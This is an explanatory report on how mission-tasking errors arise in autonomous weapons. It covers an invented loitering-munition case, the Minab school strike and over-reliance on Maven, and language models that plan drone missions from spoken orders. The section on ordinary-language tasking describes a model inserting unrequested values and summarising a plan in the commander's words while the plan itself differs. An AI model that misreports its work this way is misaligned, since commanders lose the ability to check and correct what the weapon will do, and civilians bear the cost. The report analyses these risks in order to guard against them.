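# Mission-tasking errors and operational risk in autonomous weapon systems

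## What autonomous weapons are and how a wrong task differs from a malfunction

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces control such a weapon mainly through its task, which is the set of instructions it carries at launch about what to attack, where, for how long and under what restrictions. A tasking error is a task that does not match what the commander intended, had the authority to order, or would have ordered with correct information. It can send a working weapon against an allied unit, a civilian lorry or a bridge that the commander wanted left standing. This differs from a malfunction because no repair to the weapon would have prevented the attack.

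### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American forces, is the usual point of reference. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. A standard example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles over an area while it searches for radars to attack. The crew sends it to a district where they expect enemy air defences, and it dives on a radar that starts transmitting there, without a person having selected that radar.

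An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many warships carry missile defences that can work this way. In automatic mode, the system detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile, while a sailor at a console can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected. For example, a pilot chooses a tank and fires a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to that tank. Software may find targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to hit. Under the directive, the operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a selected group. This distinction matters for tasking because the same missile can be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column it has identified, and autonomous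 when the crew sends it to look for any tank of that model.

Real attacks can be hard to classify as autonomous or not. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike in July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Human operators directed the drone towards the station, but software on board appears to have picked the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on whether "target" means the station or the specific object there.

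The user of an autonomous weapon gives up knowledge of the particular attack. The Harpy's crew knows the kind of target, the area and roughly how long the munition can stay in the air, but not which radar it will strike, when, where, or who will be standing nearby. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares full autonomy to a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether it did what he wanted when he comes home. Scharre reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that nobody can supervise and correct in time, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too.

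Not everyone accepts the American definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers machines that have existed for decades, including missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles, and landmines (which a separate clause excludes from the US directive's scope). Britain's defence ministry once used a narrower definition. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think that definition was made to fit a political aim, which seems fair. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the US defence department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its own definition, although it still defines an operator as a person.

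More recently, *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposed that programs that choose targets and direct drones should themselves count as weapons. Of these disputes, this one probably matters most for tasking, because one wrong entry in such a program could reach every drone it directs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

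Governments are also revising their own terms. States agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India, and will consider the next steps at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version of the directive. CSIS describes the order as an update, while Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as a rewrite. The deadline passed in early September, but whether the department has issued the new text is unconfirmed, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

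### The task and the tested conditions

A task consists of a target description, the area in which the weapon may search, the time after which it must stop, and restrictions such as a minimum distance from a hospital. The weapon represents the target description as a target profile, a set of signs that sensors can pick up, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal.

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile and attacks if they match. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts this with software that only advises a human. A false identification by advisory software does harm if someone acts on it, but the same mistake in an autonomous weapon can lead to a lethal attack with no person in between.

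The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. This requirement is a useful safeguard against a weapon that strays, but it helps much less when the task itself is wrong. The weapon can check its position against the area someone entered, but it has no independent record of the area the commander intended.

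Tested conditions are the terrain, weather, targets, surroundings and enemy measures, such as decoys, camouflage and jamming, in which testers have measured the weapon's reliability. If a munition identified its targets correctly in 95 of 100 trials over dry, open ground, those trials do not establish the same rate for a snowbound forest. The directive therefore requires tests in realistic surroundings against opponents who adapt, and requires commanders to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design and testing.

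### One munition, three failures

In an invented case, truck-mounted rocket launchers on a wooded ridge are shelling a brigade, and its commander wants them destroyed. Her staff task a loitering munition to attack trucks that carry rocket tubes, search a box five kilometres square on the ridge, stop after 40 minutes, and attack nothing within 300 metres of the village at the foot of the slope.

Suppose an officer mistypes one digit of the grid reference. The box now lies over the next valley, where an allied battery operates launchers of the same model. The munition flies there, finds a truck with rocket tubes and destroys it. The sensor, software and warhead have all worked. A pilot might have noticed that the launchers were pointing at the enemy and questioned the target. Scharre illustrates this kind of failure with an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m., and explains that such machines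 do exactly what people programmed them to do and cannot depart from their instructions when the instructions make no sense.

In another version of this case, the digit is correct but there is snow. Testers measured the munition's recognition only in summer, on open ground. A forestry truck is crossing the ridge with a load of logs, and under snow the stacked trunks look enough like rocket tubes for the munition to attack. The truck is a lookalike, an object that is not a lawful or intended target but that the weapon may classify as one. The task is sound, since it describes the launchers the commander wants destroyed and their location, and no part of the munition is broken. The munition cannot do this job reliably in snow, and nobody has discovered that.

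A faulty satellite-navigation receiver could lead to the same strike as the mistyped digit, even if the task is correct and the weather is fine. If the receiver reports a position several kilometres off, the munition searches the neighbouring valley as if it were the ridge and destroys the same allied launcher.

The mistyped digit and the faulty receiver leave the same burnt-out truck in the same valley, so investigators can tell them apart only with records. Comparing the commander's order with the task in the munition reveals the wrong digit. If those match, comparing the task with the munition's actual flight reveals the receiver's fault. Neither comparison would show a discrepancy in the case of the burnt forestry truck, and investigators would find the cause of that strike only by asking what weather the testers had worked in.

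Each problem needs a different remedy. A second officer who checks the box against the order, on a map that shows allied positions, would catch the wrong digit. The problem with snow requires winter trials, or a decision to ground the munition until someone has run them. The receiver needs a repair, or a backup that reveals when the two positions disagree. None of these remedies would fix the other problems. With the wrong digit entered, a flawless receiver would have guided the munition more accurately to the wrong valley, and a better recognition program would have classified the allied launcher as a launcher with higher confidence.

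These categories can overlap. If the commander would have held the munition back had she known about the missing winter trials, the launch in snow was also a tasking error under the definition given at the start. The overlap does little harm as long as investigators identify what needs fixing as well as classifying the failure.

Failures can also combine. Suppose the officer forgets to enter the 300-metre restriction around the village, which has a sawmill. On a clear summer day the omission may do no harm, because the munition can distinguish log trucks from launchers. In snow, every truck in the sawmill yard becomes a possible target. If a fault in the munition's clock then lets the search run past 40 minutes, the munition has more time to find those trucks. Each of these failures might have caused no harm on its own, so a unit may repeat one of them many times before anybody notices.

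### Unintended engagements, risk and the law

All these attacks are unintended engagements. The Department of Defense applies that term to any use of force on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. It includes collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends on what people meant to hit, so it covers both the mistyped digit and the faulty receiver.

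The directive's definition of a failure fits a wrong task less well. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed, and lists human error among the possible causes. But the munition over the wrong valley worked as designed, so an office that counts only malfunctions could leave that attack out of its statistics.

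Operational risk combines the probability of a harmful failure in use with the size of the harm. Scharre ties the probability to a particular environment and measures the consequence by the system's "damage potential", the damage it could do before a person corrects it or it stops. He compares a self-driving car on a closed track with the same car in a crowded street, where an error can kill people. Changing a weapon's task can also change the risk without changing the weapon. If the staff double the size of the search box, they expose more trucks to the same munition. A weapon that never fired would be safe but useless, so the department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, rather than to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

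Three rules of the law of war partly determine what counts as acceptable. States wrote them into the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and the US military accepts the principles although the United States never ratified the protocol. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objects and combatants, excluding soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians may be targeted only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out that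 it would break the other rules.

A target can be unauthorised because the law protects it, as with the forestry truck. A lawful target can still fall outside the rules of engagement, the orders in which a government or higher headquarters limits when and against whom its forces may use force. A launcher that has driven across a border may be one example. A target can also be lawful and permitted but outside the commander's intent, such as a launcher that her scouts are following to find its ammunition depot. The allied launcher is a military object, so the rule of distinction does not protect it, but the attack on it is unauthorised because nobody with authority wanted it. An unauthorised target can still be intended, as when a commander knowingly orders an unlawful strike on a clinic.

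Disproportionate harm to bystanders is a separate problem because it can occur even when the target is authorised. Suppose the munition finds an enemy launcher inside the correct box, parked beside a bus full of people. The munition has identified the launcher correctly, so better recognition would not save the passengers. Someone has to weigh the harm to them against the value of destroying that launcher at that moment. A pilot with a semi-autonomous missile can check what is next to the target before firing. The brigade commander has to make the judgement before launch, for every launcher the munition might find in 25 square kilometres over 40 minutes, even though the bus may not arrive until near the end of that time.

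## How a commander's intention becomes a machine's task, and where errors enter

Many people handle a commander's intention before it becomes a weapon's task. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), this work in the American forces has traditionally fallen to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Most of them see only what the person before them produced, so a wrong coordinate looks as official as a correct one and gets approved along the way.

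### From the intention to the launch

The chain starts with what the commander wants to achieve. In the invented case of the rocket launchers on the ridge, suppose she wants them out of action because a supply convoy has to cross the valley by noon. If her staff pass on only "destroy the launchers" and not the reason, whoever prepares the munition may launch it in the afternoon, when the convoy has gone and the villagers are back on the ridge road. Armies guard against this with a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to the commander what he is about to do and why. For a weapon, the backbrief has to describe the task set in the munition, including its search box and timing, because repeating the order would not show whether the task matched it.

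The next step is intelligence, where the typical error is stale data. Everyone involved knows that a launcher can drive off minutes after a drone photographs it. But an analyst may trust a ten-year-old record of a building because buildings don't move, even though the occupants can change without any change to the roof. The check is to have someone examine a fresh image and ask what the place is now, instead of whether it matches the file. It also helps to store with each fact the date someone last confirmed it, rather than the date someone last opened the file.

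The staff then choose a target, which can be a single object or a category of objects. The typical error with a single object is to pick the wrong one, such as the wrong house on the right street. The typical error with a category is to define it too broadly. "Trucks with tubes" covers rocket launchers, but also a lorry delivering drainpipes. Analysts and a lawyer can validate a single object by asking what people use it for and what its destruction would gain. To validate a category, they have to ask what else in the search area fits the description. An officer who knows rocket launchers well may not be the best person to answer, because a local forester would know more about the lorries.

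Position errors are often clerical. A latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes is 34.5 degrees, because a degree has 60 minutes. An operator who types 34.30 instead moves the target by 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometres. Reading the digits back over the radio catches a misheard number, but not one that was already wrong on the page. A second person has to work out the position separately to catch that error.

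A search area can be too large or in the wrong place, and a time limit can extend beyond the period when the information behind it is accurate. If launchers on this front usually leave within 15 minutes of firing, a weapon given 40 minutes to search will probably spend most of that time over a ridge the launcher has left, and nobody has described what is there now. Confusion over time zones can also cause errors, since many headquarters use universal time while people on the ground use local time. The map check that would catch a mistyped digit also helps here if the map is current and shows civilian sites, but staff still have to ask how long each assumption will stay true.

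Restrictions depend on lists. A no-strike list covers places that the law protects, such as schools, hospitals and places of worship. A restricted list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. The typical error is a missing entry, which is hard to notice because the list doesn't distinguish an unlisted school from empty ground. A list would be safer if it also recorded which districts had been searched, and when. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the Central Intelligence Agency mistook the building for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets held the embassy's correct location.

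Someone then enters all this into a planning system, where values from an earlier mission can remain and devices can fill in values automatically. Loeb (2002), in *"Friendly Fire" Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, described an American air controller in Afghanistan who had calculated the position of a Taliban post with a satellite-navigation receiver. After he changed its battery, the receiver showed its own position instead. The controller passed that position to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers. The check at this step is to compare the loaded task with the approved one, field by field, and to have software warn if the target lies on or near friendly forces.

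A correct task may become wrong before launch, and a launch crew that receives only a string of numbers has no way to notice. An approval that expires gives some protection, because someone has to check again after a delay.

After launch, only an update or a cancellation can correct a mistake. Either can fail because the message does not reach the weapon, or because the person who knows about the mistake cannot reach the person who can stop the attack in time. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. General John Campbell, the American commander there, said that the charity reached a US officer 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

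A long series of checks is reassuring only if the reviewers use different information. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one wrong target in ten. If they work from separate evidence, all three will miss the same wrong target once in a thousand cases. But if they all consult the same database and it is wrong, all three will approve the target, and the second and third reviews add no protection.

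### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. This land-attack type of Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to a position that people give it and does not search an area for objects that match a profile. The case is still relevant here because the missiles seem to have accurately carried out a task based on outdated data.

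Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within about a week that highly accurate guided munitions had struck the site, not weapons whose guidance had failed. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the adjacent naval base. They found that one missile struck the school's lower floor and another struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion.

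Accounts of the interval between the two hits differ. The UN mission calls it brief, and witnesses describe explosions in quick succession, but a photograph caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives it as 40 minutes. The UN finding and the witness accounts seem the better evidence. An interval of a few seconds or minutes would have made it practically impossible to cancel any further strikes after the first hit, while 40 minutes might have been enough for someone to notice the hit and do so.

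The school's separation from the base is also well documented. The building was once inside the Revolutionary Guard navy's compound. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times describes commercial images in which the dividing walls and entrances seem complete by 2017, and a 2018 image showing painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

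American responsibility for the strike on the Iranian school is close to established, although the US government has not publicly accepted it. In the first week, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, quoted officials who thought the United States was likely responsible but had reached no final conclusion. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry then found the United States responsible, which NPR says it has confirmed (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the attack, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). President Trump initially blamed Iran, and in July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

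The death toll remains uncertain because most of the figures come from Iranian officials. The UN inquiry was only beginning when Reuters (2026) reported one of the higher figures in March.

| Toll | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in the first week | Stewart and Ali |
| 168 children | Iranian officials in Geneva, mid-March | Reuters |
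| At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Military Times |
| At least 175 people | Iranian authorities, speaking to the New York Times | Human Rights Watch |
| 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers | Minab's prosecutor, and reporting by Drop Site News | Shalev; WBOI |
| 157 people, including 123 children | Independent investigators | Shalev |

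The figure 168 appears in one place as the number of children killed and in another as the total number of dead, so somebody has probably confused the two. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which partly supports the lists but not any particular total. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted all the early figures because they came only from the Iranian government. The later counts of 156 and 157 agree closely and include a breakdown of the victims, so they seem the most useful, but the US government has confirmed none of them.

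### How the wrong data reached the missile

The cause of the strike is not certain. The preliminary inquiry in March attributed it to a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had apparently created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. On this account, the error entered with the intelligence, and the later steps carried it forward without adding another. The Week reported that investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command or why nobody had caught it.

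Officials involved in the inquiry later gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account, on condition of anonymity. Their review described an accumulation of smaller decisions. An analyst in the American intelligence services had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but had logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting. Anyone who checked the target against the main database would not have seen those remarks.

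The officials also described a rushed process. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before this attack, they condensed much of that work into several minutes using Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data in one view for commanders. The school site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

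A review by Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have helped, but no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised questions about the school. The team would probably have found the football pitch if it had looked at the street, but a naval facility if it had consulted the same database.

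A no-strike entry for the school should also have raised a conflict with the target record. Either Central Command had no such entry, or it had one and the conflict did not stop the strike. If the entry was missing, somebody has to survey schools and keep the list up to date. If the entry existed but nobody acted on it, the planning system should block the release of the coordinates until a named officer has resolved the conflict.

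The dispute is over how much blame to assign for the failure to use information about the school that everyone agrees was available. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The mission classed the attack as indiscriminate and a war crime on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Both claims could be true, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a commander who sincerely believes that a building is military can still be reckless in having nobody check.

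If the preliminary findings hold, the strike fits the definition of a tasking error. The missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, but the task was wrong because, according to the American account, the commander would not have ordered it with correct information.

The inquiry's full report remains unpublished. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. CNN reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September officials were saying that the main inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike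 past November midterms*. They had not made a final decision on timing, and the Pentagon described the inquiry as ongoing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release.

### The unproven role of AI

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times reported on their letter. The article says Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications. These capabilities are a reason to ask the question, but they don't show what Maven did with this target.

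No public evidence supports the claim that software picked out the school on its own and mistook it for a military building. Reports of an old classification suggest instead that people had labelled the site as military long before Maven processed it. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missile had flown to the coordinates it received, but he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

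Staff also reportedly relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and that it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These statements could both be true, because software can work as its contract describes while its users believe it does more. A reviewer who thinks the software has already checked the date of a record has less reason to check it himself.

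A third possibility is that Maven contributed mainly through speed, by letting planners process more targets than anyone could examine properly. That fits the account of work being cut from hours to minutes. Any equally fast software would have the same effect, whether or not it used AI.

There is less evidence for over-reliance than one would expect from the number of headlines. The Straits Times also lists it among the causes, but it credits a Bloomberg investigation, and its wording is so close to the Los Angeles Times's that both articles probably rest on the same interviews. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some anomalies. If so, the missing check was technically possible. It would have caught this record only if the software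 could have read the analyst's remarks from 2019, which were in a separate system.

### Coordinates compared with an area and a category

Whereas the Minab missiles were given a position to strike, an autonomous weapon is usually given an area and a category of target, so the machine makes some decisions that the staff would otherwise make.

| Question | Task given as coordinates | Task given as an area and a category |
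|---|---|---|
| Which object will the weapon attack? | Staff decide before launch | The weapon decides during the search |
| When will it attack? | At a planned time | At any time before the limit expires |
| Who will be nearby? | Staff can study one site | Staff would have to study every place where a match might appear |
| Is the object on a no-strike list? | Software can compare one position with the list | The weapon needs every protected place in the area as an exclusion zone |
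| What can a lawyer approve? | An attack on a known object | A description, a boundary and a period |

The second kind of task, which specifies an area and a category of target, removes the check that came closest to saving the school in Minab. When a task specifies coordinates, an analyst can call up a current image of the exact place and check what is there. Apparently nobody did so in time in Minab, but someone could have. When a task specifies an area and a category, no particular building or vehicle is selected until the weapon finds it. The analyst can review the district and the description, but the image that would show what the target is does not exist until minutes or seconds before the attack. Only the weapon has that image then, although an operator may see it too if there is a link. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to lie between these two kinds of task.

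There is a reasonable argument for specifying a target by category instead of by coordinates, and it is strongest for targets that move. Coordinates go out of date, and a missile sent to them will hit whatever now stands there. A sensor on the weapon records what is there at the moment of attack. A munition that searched Minab for fast patrol boats, and recognised them reliably, would not have attacked a school, however old the database was.

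But the argument covers only the facts that a sensor can detect. Suppose planners had sent a munition to attack "buildings inside the naval compound" and had drawn the compound's boundary from the old record. The school would have been inside that boundary because it had been part of the base, and from above a former barracks or office looks much the same after children move in. The weapon would have needed to detect the playground and treat it as a reason to hold off, which a target profile made up of building shapes does not allow. The outdated data would then be in the boundary rather than the coordinates, and it would be harder to spot because a reviewer would see a large area with dozens of buildings and no aim point.

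A missing no-strike entry is also more dangerous when a task specifies an area instead of coordinates. An unlisted school is at risk in a coordinate task only if it stands at or close to the chosen point, whereas in an area task it is at risk wherever a match might appear nearby. The no-strike list therefore has to be complete for the whole area. If staff lack the time to survey all of it, they are in effect treating every unexamined place as free of civilians.

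One stale record in a list of coordinates sends weapons to one wrong site and leaves the rest of the list unaffected, whereas a mistake in a category or boundary goes into every munition that carries the task. If 20 munitions search for "trucks with tubes", a lorry carrying drainpipes fits the description in all 20, and any of them could attack it. But a single mistake in a shared description is easier to correct than 20 separate mistakes, if somebody finds it before launch.

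### Giving tasks in ordinary language

Armed forces and companies are trying to let commanders instruct drones in ordinary speech or writing. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation, can turn such an order into a plan. In a typical arrangement, speech-recognition software transcribes the spoken order. The model receives that text with a map and lists of the available drones and the commands they can carry out. It works out which places and objects the words refer to, divides the job into steps and fills in the values each command needs, such as a position, a height or a time limit. Ordinary software then checks whether the drones can fly the plan and sends it to them.

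Suppose the brigade commander says, "Hit the launchers on the ridge before the convoy gets there, and stay well clear of the village." Her staff know which ridge she means because they have been talking about it all morning, but the model's map shows two. "There" could mean the ridge, the valley or the crossing, and "before" gives a deadline only if the convoy's timetable is known. A plan that resolves these ambiguities wrongly can still look sensible on the screen.

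The commander does not state everything she means. Her scouts are hidden on the northern slope, and she would never want a munition to search there. A human subordinate who had attended the morning briefing would exclude the slope without being told. The model can do so only if someone has put the scouts' position into its instructions or its map. This differs from ambiguity because her order does not contain the limit, so even a careful reading would not find it.

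The model can also add details that the commander never gave. A drone's command may require a distance in metres when she said only "well clear". A model that has to fill the field may enter 200 because it is plausible, while her standing orders may require 300. Once the number is in the plan, it looks no different from one she gave. Software can reduce this danger by marking whether each value came from the order, a standing rule or the model, and by not proceeding until a person has confirmed every value the model supplied.

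Spoken orders add their own errors. "Fifteen minutes" and "fifty minutes" sound alike over a bad radio. If the recognition software drops the "not" from "do not search north of the road", the machine receives an order to search there.

The system can repeat the task to the commander as a safeguard, but this readback is less reliable if the model that wrote the plan also summarises it. The summary may follow the commander's original words while the plan contains something else. For example, the model could report "I will attack the launchers on the ridge and stay well clear of the village" even if the plan has the wrong ridge. A more reliable readback comes from a separate, fixed program that reads only the finished plan and draws it on a map, with the mission area, the time limit and the distances in figures, so the commander can see that the area is over the wrong ridge.

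Experiments with civilian drones give some idea of the error rates. *UAV-VLA* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot, Lykov and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with a model that finds objects in satellite images. A user typed a request for a flight to certain objects, such as buildings, and the system located them in the image and wrote a flight plan. Across 30 satellite images, the system produced plans about six and a half times as fast as an experienced human operator. Its routes differed in length from the operator's by 22 per cent, and its points lay on average 34 metres from the nearest matching points in the operator's plans.

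An average error of 34 metres may hardly matter for a survey flight, but in Minab less than 100 yards (91 metres) separated the school from the naval installation. The average also hides larger errors, and measuring to the nearest point on the human's list is generous, because it gives credit for coming close to any listed object, even if the request meant another one.

*UAV-CodeAgents* (2025), a later experiment by much the same group, used several model-driven agents to plan searches for industrial fires and wildfires from satellite images. The system produced a successful mission in 93 per cent of cases and took about 97 seconds on average. It did better when the researchers reduced the randomness in the model's choice of words. Because of this randomness, the same order can lead to different plans on different occasions. A good plan in a demonstration therefore does not guarantee a good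 one for the next mission, and someone has to check each plan before the drones fly it.

The 7 per cent failure rate should not be applied directly to weapons, though it would be alarming in one. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so both error rates are probably out of date. Military orders are also harder in ways that these experiments did not test. The drones did not have to deal with people hiding from them, and neither experiment measured how often a plan broke a limit that the user had left unstated. For a weapon, that rate would be more useful than the success rate.

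Much less is known about military trials. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense opened a 100-million-dollar prize competition for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones in plain language. The prize is good evidence that the department wants such software, but it provides little information about how often the software misreads an order. Operators have also given in-flight directives to the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft that the company Anduril is developing for the US Air Force. A flight in which an aircraft carries out its directives shows that the link and the software can work. Measuring an error rate would require giving many orders, including vague and contradictory ones, and counting the plans that differed from what the speaker meant.

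Orders given during flight can also change a task after the staff have finished checking it. Suppose the munition is already circling when the commander says, "Search the southern road instead." She has changed the search area without saying whether the 300-metre restriction around the village still applies, whether the 40 minutes start again, or whether the old target description still applies on a road full of ordinary lorries. A system can keep every restriction she has not explicitly lifted, or it can treat her words as a new task and drop the old one. Designers have to choose between these rules before the first flight, and the commander has to know which one they chose.

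## Improvised use on the battlefield

Improvised use means using a weapon for a task, or in conditions, for which nobody designed, tested or approved it. This can happen even when staff enter a task exactly as the commander meant it. It isn't always reckless, since a unit under fire may have nothing better and some improvised weapons work well. But the unit then has no reliability figure, or only one measured in different conditions.

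### Why units go beyond the tests

Jamming is the main reason for using autonomous drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally flies a small attack drone by radio while watching its video, and a jammer drowns out that link with noise on the same frequencies. Both armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Russia has responded partly with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Ukraine has put more effort into onboard software. A drone that can fly without a link to its operator isn't stopped by this jamming and doesn't reveal where the operator is.

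When the link is lost, the software also has to do alone a job it had only helped the pilot with. Mediocre recognition software may be good enough while a pilot is watching, because the pilot will notice if it locks on to a barn. Trials in which a pilot corrected the software's mistakes are a poor guide to how it performs by itself.

Cheap add-on modules make it easy to give existing drones target lock. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells one called the TFL-1, which includes a camera and fits drones made by others. The company claims that the module costs from 150 dollars, adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times. If a 1,000-dollar drone hits once in ten flights, each hit costs 10,000 dollars. Adding a 150-dollar module would cut that to 5,750 dollars if the hit rate doubled, or 2,300 dollars if it rose fivefold. If the company's figures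 are roughly right, few commanders would turn the module down. However, the hit rate does not measure how often the module locks on to the wrong target.

Adding a module to an aircraft also creates a combination that may never have flown in a trial. The maker may have tested the module on a slow quadcopter, while a brigade fits it to a faster aircraft with a different view of the ground. Good results from separate tests of the module and the aircraft don't show that the two will work well together.

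Software can change faster than anyone can run trials. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as the enemy refines its ways of evading them. A unit that loads an update is using a version that the trials did not cover, but the enemy learns to fool the old version if the unit keeps it.

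Developers also produce new weapons quickly. A Ukrainian manufacturer took an interceptor drone from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Russian developers first tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

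A commander whose position is under attack weighs a near-certain loss today against the possibility that a weapon will hit the wrong thing. People near the target bear most of that risk but have no say in the decision. Armed forces can formally waive reviews for urgent need, but a unit that fits a module in its own workshop may never request a waiver.

### Guidance and target selection

Human operators choose the targets for many of the "AI drones" in Ukraine. In what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. A drone used this way is semi-autonomous, whereas one that selects its own targets is given only a category of object and an area to search.

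The time a drone flies on its own also differs. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies on its own for 18 seconds if the pilot marks a vehicle from 500 metres away, and the pilot has just seen the vehicle and its surroundings. A drone that crosses 14 kilometres without a link at the same speed flies on its own for more than eight minutes, towards something that nobody has looked at from the air that day.

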